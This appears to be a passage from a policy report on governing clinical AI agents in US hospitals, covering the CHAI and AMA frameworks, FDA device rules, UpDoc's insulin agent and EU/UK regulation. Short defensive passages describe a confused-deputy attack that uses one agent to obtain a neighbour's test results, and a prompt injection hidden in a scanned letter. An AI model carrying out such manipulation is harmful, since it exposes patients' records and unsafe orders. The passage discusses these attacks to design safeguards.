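The framework gives hospitals little help in deciding when an agent is good enough. The Coalition describes its numbers as reference points and advises hospitals to set their own thresholds from local results. For many measures, the cited research contains no threshold. Some citations have little to do with the measure they accompany. For abandoned phone calls, the Coalition cites a study of how patients used online health services between 1999 and 2002, and notes that the study did not measure abandoned calls. For two other measures, the Coalition could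 not verify the source it had received. Several other citations come from finance, law or software engineering.

CHAI is open about the limits of its framework, which makes the framework more trustworthy but also shows how early the field is. Its *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* explains that the measures came from a literature review and from members, who filled in a standard slide template. CHAI anonymised the submissions, so readers cannot tell whether a company proposed a measure on which its own product does well. CHAI also acknowledges that data on real-world outcomes is scarce.

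A separate chart from CHAI arranges the measures by six types of action and ten areas of risk, and marks where measures are missing. Another CHAI version, with six areas of risk, listed 32 gaps. It had 17 measures for calling tools but none for how agents interpret health data or hand information to people and other agents. The consent labels are meant to control those activities, so a hospital that adopted the labels might have to devise its own test, such as sending the analytics agent 100 requests that patients had not consented to. If the agent refused all 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

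The Coalition suggests choosing safety measures by asking clinicians how they would supervise a member of staff doing the agent's job. A manager might listen to a new receptionist's first calls, check the bookings and make sure the receptionist knows when to fetch a nurse. The Coalition also suggests asking what the agent could get wrong that a person almost certainly would not. For example, an agent might keep offering appointments for Tuesday after a caller describes chest pain, which a receptionist would be very unlikely to do.

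### Using fixed procedures instead of agents

The Coalition recommends fixed, validated procedures, which it calls "skills", instead of agents for the many tasks where autonomy adds nothing. For example, ordinary code can check whether a patient's last kidney test is more than three months old, because the steps are always the same.

This could prevent many errors. In the earlier example, a task has 20 steps, each 99% reliable. If fixed code handled 15 of them perfectly, the agent could make mistakes on only five, and the share of tasks completed without error would rise from about 82% to about 95%. The gain would be somewhat smaller in practice because real code also has faults.

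Fixed procedures are also easier to evaluate, because evaluators can check whether each step happened. An agent may reach the same goal in several reasonable ways, so the Coalition advises evaluators to compare its plan with expert judgement or with a set of acceptable plans.

### Keeping track of agents inside a hospital

A hospital cannot supervise agents it does not know about. The Coalition reports that one health system found roughly three times as many agents as uses that had passed formal review, though it does not name the system or give the underlying numbers. Staff had built these agents in approved "low-code" tools, which let people without programming skills assemble software from ready-made parts. The ratio suggests that approving a tool gives a hospital little control over what its staff build with it. It does not mean that two-thirds of the agents were unauthorised, because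 one approved use may need several agents.

Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, describes the problem of agent sprawl, in which departments build duplicate agents, nobody is clearly accountable for them, and an agent may keep its permissions after its project ends. Sisodia proposes managing each agent over its whole life, including removing its access when it is no longer needed.

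Some of these agents already do consequential work. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an online book chapter for academic hospitals, describes a tool from the health records company Epic that can search clinical data and fill in sets of orders in advance. Other agents submit treatment approval requests to insurers without a person starting the process, and some inbox tools can be set up to send replies to patients.

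An inventory is the basic remedy. The entry for the clinic's voice agent might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The manager of the booking office, by name |
| Purpose | Booking and changing appointments |
| May read | Phone numbers, preferred language, medication lists, free appointments |
| May write | Bookings, and draft messages to a nurse |
| May not do | Open other results, order drugs or export lists of patients |
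| Log | Each request, the data returned, the purpose and the person or agent who asked |
| Shutdown | The owner or the security team can stop it, and calls then go to reception |
| Expiry | Access ends after six months unless the owner renews it |

The permissions in this entry follow the principle of least privilege. The shutdown entry has to include a plan for handling the calls, because a hospital that depends on an agent may hesitate to switch it off if nobody is ready to take over. The expiry date ends permissions that would otherwise remain after a project is over.

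According to Ferrum Health, the joint guidance on agentic AI that national cybersecurity agencies published in 2026 lists excessive privilege as its first risk. Ferrum is a clinical AI company with a commercial interest in hospitals' concerns about this. It explains that agents often receive broad permissions when a hospital sets them up and rarely lose them, and that damage can spread between agents that trust each other.

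Security specialists call a program with wide permissions a confused deputy when another program tricks it into misusing them. Suppose a caller persuades the voice agent to ask a records agent for a neighbour's test results. The voice agent cannot open those results itself, but the records agent can, and it trusts requests from the voice agent. A basic log would show only that one approved agent answered another. To prevent this, the records agent has to check who originated the request and why, so the purpose label serves as a security control as well as a privacy one.

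### The AMA's four questions

The AMA's approach to agents starts from *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, an August 2026 framework it produced with the Digital Medicine Society. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA insists that physicians remain central to care and cannot be replaced, although their individual tasks will change.

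The October framework covers agents that perform clinical functions. Its main principle is that these agents must be supported by evidence and must keep performing well, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026). Its four questions concern which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations it may perform them and who is accountable for its actions. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that these questions also guide the AMA's approach to liability and licensure.

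The phrase "earn clinical authority" implies that an agent would gain authority differently from a doctor, whose medical licence gives broad authority after years of training and examinations. An agent would presumably gain authority one task at a time, so good results with metformin renewals would not entitle it to renew an anticoagulant prescription. It could also lose that authority if its performance slipped or the developer replaced the underlying model.

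The table applies the subjects of the AMA's questions, together with its principle on evidence, to Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah.

| Subject | Doctronic's renewals |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | The agent may renew drugs on an agreed list. It may not start a drug or change a dose. |
| Permitted situations | The patient must live in Utah and already have a prescription. If the pharmacy network holds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician. |
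| Evidence | The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of recommendations to renew. A doctor checked every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. |
| Accountability | Each renewal has a doctor's name on it, but the state will not discipline that doctor merely for being named. Patients can still sue. |

This evidence supports letting the agent prepare renewals for a doctor, but not letting it send them on its own, because all the published results come from cases in which a doctor could step in. The accountability row is also weak, because a patient would reasonably expect the doctor named on a prescription to have taken responsibility for it.

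An agent can be given authority to act alone only after someone has reduced its supervision and measured the results, as in staged autonomy. The AMA probably would not accept the final stage, given its other policies.

### Licences and liability

At its annual meeting in June 2026, the AMA adopted policies that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. AI used for diagnosis, prescribing or managing care must work as part of a physician-led team, according to Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. In November, AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* set out a further policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* makes the same distinction between a tool that supports care and the practice of medicine.

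Together, these policies seem to rule out independent practice by an agent, however strong the evidence. Good evidence might still allow an agent to do a task within a physician-led team.

The AMA's argument about licences has some force. A licence allows a state board to examine a doctor's qualifications, investigate complaints and end the doctor's career, and the fear of losing it encourages care. That threat doesn't work on software, but a state could hold the developer responsible by approving a product for named tasks and withdrawing approval after serious errors. Utah's agreement with Doctronic already works somewhat like this. The AMA's argument is therefore stronger against giving AI a physician's licence than against creating a new kind of permission for its developer.

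The AMA published a separate framework on liability on 29 October. It describes how different parties should share responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* The AMA says clear accountability protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Its 2019 policy already called for developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for the system's failures and insure against them.

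The metformin patient's case shows why it is hard to write a single rule for assigning blame. Suppose an agent renews her full dose after her eGFR has dropped to 24, and she becomes seriously ill. If the agent had the new result and misread it, the developer is mainly at fault. If the hospital's connection gave the agent last year's result, the hospital is mainly at fault. If a doctor saw a clear warning and approved the order anyway, the doctor shares the blame. A court would need the agent's log to determine which of these happened, and the doctor would need it for a defence.

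Attestation could shift too much of this blame onto clinicians. A doctor who has 15 seconds to review each order will sign some that are wrong, and the signatures will make the doctor look responsible for errors that the schedule made almost inevitable. Attestation is fair only if hospitals also give reviewers enough time and information to find mistakes.

### Physician oversight and scarce doctors

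Requiring a physician to review every decision limits how many patients an agent can serve. A doctor who spends two minutes on each renewal can approve 240 in an eight-hour day. Checking only one in ten would let the doctor cover 2,400 in the same time. That could get medicine to some people who would otherwise go without it, in towns with no doctor and among the roughly one in five Utah adults who have no regular doctor.

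Supporters of more autonomy argue that these patients have no attentive physician, so the fair comparison is with no care. The NOHARM study gives this some support, because doing nothing risked severe harm in more cases than following the advice of any AI system it tested. However, the study used written cases, and the systems gave advice without acting on it. No care is also often the wrong comparison, because many patients without a doctor can turn to a pharmacist, a nurse or a telehealth service.

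Physicians also see some of these benefits. A 2026 resolution from within the AMA notes that AI can help rural primary care doctors offer care closer to what is available in cities. It also mentions Doctronic's trial and a bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, that would explore letting approved AI prescribe drugs. Doctors argue that AI improves access by helping physicians reach more patients, while the companies argue that it can eventually provide care without a physician.

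Both sides have money at stake. The AMA represents physicians, whose incomes depend partly on work that the law reserves for them, and it campaigns against letting other health professionals do more of that work. Companies such as Doctronic can serve more patients at lower cost if they employ fewer doctors. State officials who approve such trials want to expand access cheaply and attract business. These interests are a reason to demand independent data from everyone involved, but they don't show whether unsupervised agents are safe.

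The AMA's case also depends on physicians catching errors, and experiments show that they miss many. Oversight could therefore slow access to care without making it much safer. But this is a weak argument for removing review, because an agent's mistakes will harm more people if nobody checks its work. A reasonable compromise would use physicians' time where it is most likely to matter, such as on prescriptions for anticoagulants or for patients with failing kidneys, and let trained pharmacists check simpler renewals. Somebody would still need to measure how many errors each group catches.

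### Adoption and effects on errors

By early December 2026, the Coalition's guide had been available to hospitals for about four months and the AMA's framework for less than two. The Coalition's launch announcement includes no figures on how many hospitals intend to use the guide and no comparison of error rates with and without it. The Coalition invites hospitals to adapt the testing framework, which it publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub, and to send back improvements.

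The Coalition has one promising way to influence hospitals, through its work with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The two have worked on governance playbooks for AI in general, meant to help hospitals put it safely into practice. The playbooks cover risk assessment, data management, outside suppliers and staff training, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. If the Joint Commission ever made similar steps a condition of accreditation, many hospitals would have a strong reason to comply. The AMA has no comparable power over hospitals, but it can lobby legislators, and in October it called for risk-based oversight by the FDA.

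A hospital could adopt the Coalition's safeguards by filling in an inventory, appointing an owner for each agent and requiring attestation, yet miss as many errors as before. Researchers could test the safeguards by introducing them in some departments several months before others, in random order. They would plant the same kinds of errors in every department, such as an outdated kidney result, a request outside the patient's consent and a caller with chest pain. If the safeguards work, departments that have adopted them should stop more of these errors before they reach a patient or the record. The researchers should also count the sound work that the safeguards delay.

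## How the US Food and Drug Administration treats clinical agents

The FDA can keep a medical device off the American market, whereas hospitals are free to ignore advice from the Coalition for Health AI or the AMA. The FDA's power over a clinical agent depends on whether the agent is a device, and federal law exempts a good deal of software that advises doctors. The agency has cleared one product in which an AI agent talks to patients about their insulin, though fixed rules calculate the dose. It is still consulting on how to assess agents that make clinical decisions themselves.

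### Four tests for decision support

Under US law, a product, including software, is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from this definition, including software for administrative support of a health care facility. FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, classes such software as probably not a device. An agent that only books appointments should therefore fall outside FDA's control.

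Software that advises on care is exempt only if it passes all four of the following tests, described by the law firms Cooley in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone in *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's history.
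3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Step 6* counts interpreting what an image or signal means for the patient as analysing it, so software can fail the first test without reading a scan itself. Software that relies only on separate measurements generally remains exempt, according to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. An agent could therefore use last week's eGFR, but would probably become a device if it read trends from a continuous glucose monitor.

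The fourth test concerns what the maker intends, which may differ from what doctors do. Citations can help a doctor review the basis for a recommendation, but in the study of 46 physicians they made wrong advice more persuasive. An agent that provides them could therefore pass the test and still mislead doctors.

### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on when clinical decision support software counts as a medical device. Under the 2022 version, software was a device if it gave a doctor a single, specific answer instead of a list of options. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that the agency had imposed unnecessary conditions with little basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

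The FDA now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. Such software may still legally be a device, but the agency does not plan to enforce the device rules against it. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change a bit confusing, because software that gives a specific treatment output still fails the third test under the guidance. The developer also has to judge when only one option is appropriate, and an agent may get this wrong.

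The FDA made the change without seeking public comment, as National Law Review notes. A day later it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) predicted that many tools that suggest diagnoses or take histories could now reach clinics without FDA review. The change is narrower than that might suggest, because guidance cannot alter the statute's four tests, which still exclude software that advises patients directly.

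### Three agents under the tests

The table applies the tests to an agent that drafts notes, an agent that advises a doctor on doses, and an agent that renews prescriptions. The dosing agent appears twice because its legal status depends on the advice it gives. The classifications are inferences from the published tests, not FDA rulings.

| What the agent does | Deciding point | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
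| Drafts a note of the visit for the doctor to sign | It records information and recommends nothing | Probably not a device |
| Tells the doctor to stop metformin because the eGFR is 24 | Only one option is appropriate, and the doctor can check the result and the drug label | The FDA would probably not enforce the device rules |
| Tells the doctor to choose one of several reasonable insulin doses | It gives a specific treatment output although other options exist | Probably a device |
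| Renews the metformin itself | No professional receives a recommendation to review | A device |

The note-drafting agent could lose its exemption if it also suggested diagnoses and treatments, which Goodman and Morgan expect software that records consultations to start doing. Those suggestions would have to pass the four tests, and a doctor who does not remember the conversation well could struggle to check them.

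Staged autonomy can change the legal position of the agent that renews prescriptions. While a doctor approves every renewal, the developer can argue that the agent only makes recommendations to a professional. That argument is already doubtful for Doctronic, whose system also interviews the patient. It fails once the prescription goes to the pharmacy before a doctor has seen it, even if the software has not changed.

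Some companies design their products to stay outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Keeping a doctor in the process can help a company avoid review, so it has a reason to include one even if that doctor has little time to check anything.

### The insulin agent the FDA has cleared

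Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. If there is no suitable predicate, a low- or moderate-risk device can go through the De Novo route, which creates a new category. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

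UpDoc, a Californian company, obtained 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025, 85 days after the FDA received its application. The product helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA (2025), in its clearance letter and the company's summary, and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describe how it works:

1. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose.
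2. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by typing or by talking to the "UpDoc Agent".
3. A separate program calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, it cannot change the dose by more than 20% at a time.
4. The agent passes on the new instructions. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

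Neither document mentions a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers from UpDoc's patents and public statements that a language model runs the conversation while fixed code sets the dose. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, could not establish whether UpDoc's June 2026 launch announcement referred to this clearance or a newer one. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc described its product in that announcement as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models.

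Yet in September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. This may be compatible with the clearance of UpDoc's product. An earlier FDA document defined a generative AI device as one in which a generative AI model is "integral to the device's output or functionality", and the agency may regard UpDoc's agent as another way to enter data. On this evidence, the FDA has cleared a product that probably uses a language model to talk to patients, but it has not authorised any language model to make a clinical decision.

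UpDoc's design prevents the model from inventing a dose, but the model can still pass on the wrong facts. If it repeatedly recorded a patient's blood sugar as too high, the program would follow its rules correctly and keep raising the dose. Four increases of 20% roughly double the dose (1.2^4 is about 2.07), which would take less than two weeks if the clinician allowed an increase every three days. The 20% limit would slow the rise, which would stop when the dose reached the clinician's maximum.

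The FDA cleared UpDoc without any clinical testing. The company submitted software tests, security tests and usability studies with patients and clinicians. UpDoc's predicate, d-Nav, also calculated insulin doses but had no conversational agent. The tests and studies are reasonable evidence for a dose calculator, but they show little about how often the agent mishears people at home. An agent that chose the treatment itself would need much more evidence.

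### Changes to the software

A developer can improve an agent every week, but a new 510(k) submission for each change would take months. The FDA can therefore approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. The developer can then make those changes without a new submission.

UpDoc's plan allows new languages, additional insulins, different default glucose targets and new ways of entering data. All tests must pass, and the calculation must remain deterministic (the same inputs always give the same dose). A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety.

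Under such a plan, the developer of a prescribing agent who wanted to switch to a faster model, as Google did halfway through its Boston study of AMIE, would have to repeat the agreed tests or go back to the FDA. The plan would work less well if an outside supplier changed the model without telling the developer. A 100% pass rate is also much harder to meet in conversation than in arithmetic, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, some of which may mislead.

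### Cybersecurity and monitoring

Since 2023, makers of connected devices have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and a list of each device's software components. These requirements would help identify a weak login or an outdated component in an agent. They would reveal a vulnerability to prompt injection only if the maker tested for it, for example by hiding a false instruction in a scanned letter, because an agent can follow such an instruction even when every component works as designed.

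The FDA can also order studies of some devices after release, but routine performance monitoring is mostly up to makers and hospitals. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are too loose. In September 2025 the agency asked for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use (Malek, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

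Monitoring is the best way to notice that an agent is getting worse, but it takes many cases. If an agent's error rate rose from 1% to 2%, reviewers would need to check roughly 1,000 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the change statistically. A clinic that reviewed 100 decisions a month would need ten months, or longer if its reviewers missed some of the errors. A developer could find the problem much sooner by pooling results from many clinics.

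### What adverse event reports can show

Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

UpDoc shares a product code with other drug-dose calculators. *K253281*, a page on an unofficial site that copies FDA data, lists 1,390 reports under that code, all of them about malfunctions. It does not separate UpDoc's reports from those of other products, so readers cannot judge UpDoc's safety from the total. The reports are also unverified, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many times patients used each product.

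Reports can also miss agents' errors because many of them do not look like malfunctions. If an agent renews metformin for a patient with failing kidneys and she falls ill three weeks later, her hospital may attribute the illness to kidney disease. If an agent seriously harmed one patient in every 10,000 renewals, and someone recognised and reported a tenth of those harms, 100,000 renewals would result in ten injured patients and one report. Reports are good for finding dramatic failures that staff can easily connect to the device, such as an app that displays the wrong insulin dose.

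The reporting duty also applies only to devices, so it does not cover a tool that passes the four tests, even if doctors rely on it every day. Public databases of AI incidents cover a wider range of products, but they depend largely on news coverage and cannot show how often products cause harm either.

### Twenty-six questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency states on the paper's web page that it is not guidance and does not settle whether new legal powers are needed. The agency took years to issue key guidance after its first discussion paper on AI in 2019, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

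The FDA proposes to judge risk on two scales, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). The first is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The second is how independent the software is, with four levels: it informs without directing, directs someone to act, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts with full autonomy. Doctronic's first stage would be at the third level, and its later stages would move towards the fourth.

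The FDA is also considering a "competency-based" assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. Software would first take benchmark tests, which for an agent would include planning and carrying out a multistep task, and then go through clinical confirmation. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), clinical confirmation could range from a test on old records, through silent mode, to a prospective study. The agency would test the finished product, including its instructions and guardrails, since the same model can behave very differently in two products.

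The comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner can assume that a doctor who manages a difficult case will also manage an easier version of it, but *PhysicianBench* and the other benchmarks show that agents fail unevenly. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the idea of general competence and asks for tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate. Such tests would fit the evidence better than a general examination.

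The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients would get useful products sooner, but some would also encounter errors that a longer trial would have found. Lenz notes that the agency has proposed such exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. The exchange would be easier to defend if the agency decided in advance which monitoring results would take a product off the market.

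The FDA's questions about agents concern multi-step action, the use of outside tools and the shrinking opportunity for human review. The agency does not propose separate rules for agents. When a device maker uses another company's model, the agency suggests that the supplier could give the FDA a confidential file for the device maker to refer to. Submitting the file would be voluntary, so a supplier with little interest in the medical market might not do so.

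The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber, which represents device makers among other businesses, supports the two scales but wants objective criteria for placing products on them. It also opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default. Its example is a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at her next appointment, which is indeed much safer than one that tells her to change her medicine today. But the FDA has good reason to look harder at tools for patients, because a patient may not know that her eGFR was measured, whereas a doctor can see that a value of 24 rules out metformin.

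*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that organisations of health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. The AMA asked the agency to match its oversight to the risk. The patient group Generation Patient represents young adults with long-term conditions. Its policy director, Luis Gil Abinader, told MedTech Dive that the group wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies sell them for health purposes. This position goes well beyond the consultation, since a general chatbot with no stated medical purpose is usually not a device.

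### AI therapists and the question of supervision

The FDA had already discussed autonomy with outside experts in November 2025, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to consider generative AI for mental health. The committee advises the agency but cannot set rules. Mondaq reports that the FDA stressed the need to distinguish systems that a health professional supervises from those that diagnose or treat patients alone. People may also be unable to tell a regulated therapy device from a wellness app.

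Supervision is particularly difficult in therapy because the conversation is the treatment. A doctor can stop a prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, but a therapist who reads a transcript the next morning cannot change what the software told a suicidal patient. The system has to recognise the danger during the conversation and escalate. Goodman and Morgan make the same point about agents in general, comparing the supervisor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a pupil turns up at the office. An agent that does not recognise its own limits will not alert its supervisor.

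The British company Limbic already offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. It does so under TEMPO, an FDA pilot scheme that exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real patients. Innolitics describes Limbic's product, Unpacked, as possibly the first generative AI device in the United States to do substantial clinical work under such an arrangement. TEMPO could produce evidence that a laboratory test cannot, but taking part does not mean that the FDA has authorised a product.

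### ADVOCATE's planned heart agents

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a federal agency that funds ambitious medical research, announced a programme called ADVOCATE in January 2026. The programme aims to build an agent that helps people manage heart disease between appointments and to take it through FDA authorisation. A second AI agent would supervise such agents once they are in use, and health systems would test them with patients.

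The plan addresses a staff shortage, since no clinic can watch every patient with heart failure around the clock. The agent might detect that a man has gained five pounds in a week and raise his dose of Lasix the same day. But if it mishears his weight and the supervising agent relies on the same figure, the supervising agent will approve the wrong dose. Researchers could test for this by planting errors in the weights, laboratory results and drug lists.

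UpDoc's route to market would probably not suit an agent that chooses treatments. Innolitics expects that products that select therapy autonomously will raise new safety questions and may need the De Novo route or more clinical evidence. The health department's statement of September 2026 implies that ADVOCATE had not produced an authorised agent by then. ADVOCATE is still a research plan, and no evidence from patients supports its supervising agent.

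### Can a state waive federal law?

Utah's agreement with Doctronic suspends state rules on licensing and telehealth, but a state cannot suspend an act of Congress. If software that renews prescriptions is a medical device, selling it without FDA authorisation is still unlawful in Utah. Under the four tests, it appears to be a device, at least once a doctor no longer approves each renewal.

Utah's defenders can reply that states, not the FDA, regulate the practice of medicine. Doctronic's AI does a doctor's job, they can argue, so the state may decide who is allowed to do it. But the FDA's authority depends on what a product is for, and a state cannot remove a product from federal control by calling its work medical practice. The boundary between state and federal authority is still unsettled. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts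 question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

A second federal rule lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Doctronic has a partial answer, because every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, but it is much less clear whether that is enough when the doctor has not seen the case. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would change the rule to let an AI count as a practitioner, but only with both state permission and FDA authorisation. The bill suggests that its sponsors doubt whether current law allows this.

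The question may not reach a court soon. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, and Marty Makary, its commissioner in January 2026, said the agency should "get out of the way" of AI, as Goodman and Morgan report. Only the federal government can enforce this law, so Utah's medical board could not sue Doctronic under it. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1985 that courts generally cannot review an FDA decision not to act.

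That protection could end quickly, because the agency can change its position without new legislation. By August 2026 the FDA had a new leader, Acting Commissioner Kyle Diamantas (FDA, 2026). If the agency decided to act against unauthorised prescribing agents, Doctronic would have to stop or seek authorisation, even with the state's waiver.

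## European Union and British rules for clinical agents

Two European Union laws cover a clinical agent that makes treatment decisions. The Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021 and requires evidence of safety before sale. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties such as keeping logs and making human oversight possible, but in July 2026 the EU postponed those duties for medical devices until August 2028. Britain regulates AI software under device rules from 2002, and a national commission recommended substantial changes to them in September 2026.

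### A blood pressure agent under the device rules

Suppose a company builds an agent that adjusts blood pressure drugs between appointments. A patient takes 5 mg of amlodipine a day, measures his blood pressure at home, and sees his doctor every three months. The agent reads a week of results, asks him about dizziness and swollen ankles, and sends the pharmacy an order for 10 mg.

The agent is medical device software because its maker intends it to treat a disease. European law sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation classifies software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, according to the harm those decisions may cause:

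| Harm that a decision may cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible damage to health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or the need for surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm | IIa |

The blood pressure agent probably belongs in class IIb or III. Too high a dose could make an older patient faint and break a hip, and some patients die after such a fall. The company could argue for IIb by limiting the agent to small dose changes and excluding frail patients.

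Rule 11 fits agents awkwardly because it describes software that informs a decision, while this agent makes the decision itself. A regulator is unlikely to be more lenient for that reason, since nobody can reject a bad dose before the order goes out. If the agent controlled a drug pump instead of ordering tablets, another rule could put it in class III as a closed-loop system.

Under rules already in force, the company needs a certificate from a notified body if the agent is in any class above I. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. It examines the clinical evidence, the risk management and the plan for monitoring the product after sale. Once the agent is in use, the same rules require the company to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died.

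### What the AI Act adds

A medical device that runs on AI is high-risk under the AI Act if a notified body has to assess it. The blood pressure agent would therefore be high-risk in class IIa, IIb or III. Four of the resulting duties matter most for an agent:

- **Risk management.** The maker has to look for foreseeable risks throughout the product's life and test the agent against thresholds set in advance. Utah's agreement with Doctronic had no such thresholds. The Act leaves the maker to choose them, however, so a notified body has to judge whether they are strict enough.
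- **Logs.** The agent must record events automatically. A useful entry for a dose change would include the readings, the patient's answers, the version of the model and the order. The maker and the hospital must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which may be too short if a doctor discovers kidney damage after eight.
- **Human oversight.** The maker has to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The hospital has to give this job to people with the necessary training, authority and support.
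- **Monitoring after sale.** The maker has to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance for as long as it is in use.

If the maker built the agent on another company's language model, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The FDA has suggested only a voluntary arrangement.

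An agent that only books appointments has no medical purpose, so it is not a device and is not high-risk by this route. The July regulation clarifies that AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or automation is not a "safety component" of a product, unless its failure would endanger health. A booking agent could lose its exemption if it started deciding which patients can wait, because judging how urgently a caller with chest pain needs a doctor is a medical task. The AI Act separately lists emergency patient triage as high-risk.

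### Which duties apply and when

The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were taking longer than planned to set up. The revised timetable is below.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Device certificate, monitoring and incident reports | Already in force |
| Helping staff to understand the AI they use | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
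| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking synthetic speech and text as AI-generated, for systems already on sale in August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

A booking agent that telephones patients is therefore already subject to the duties on disclosure and synthetic speech, even though it is not high-risk. Those duties also cover the blood pressure agent, but the AI Act's rules on its logs and human oversight do not apply until August 2028.

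Some agents will be exempt from those rules for longer. If a company lawfully sells its first copy of a product before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that product without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as such a change. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and keep an old language model, even if a newer one would make fewer mistakes. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those made for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

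Notified bodies also need time to prepare. The European Parliament and Council created a list of codes for the types of AI that each body is competent to assess, and one code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". But that code is for systems that no other code covers, and generative AI has its own code. A notified body with experience of chatbots might therefore claim to be qualified to assess an agent built on a language model, even if it has never tested how such a system uses tools or recovers from errors.

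### Proposed changes to the device rules

The AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply directly to medical devices. The Act has two lists of product laws, and the duties apply directly to products covered by the first, which currently include medical devices. If medical devices were moved to the second list, almost none of the duties would apply directly, and medical device law would have to include equivalent requirements.

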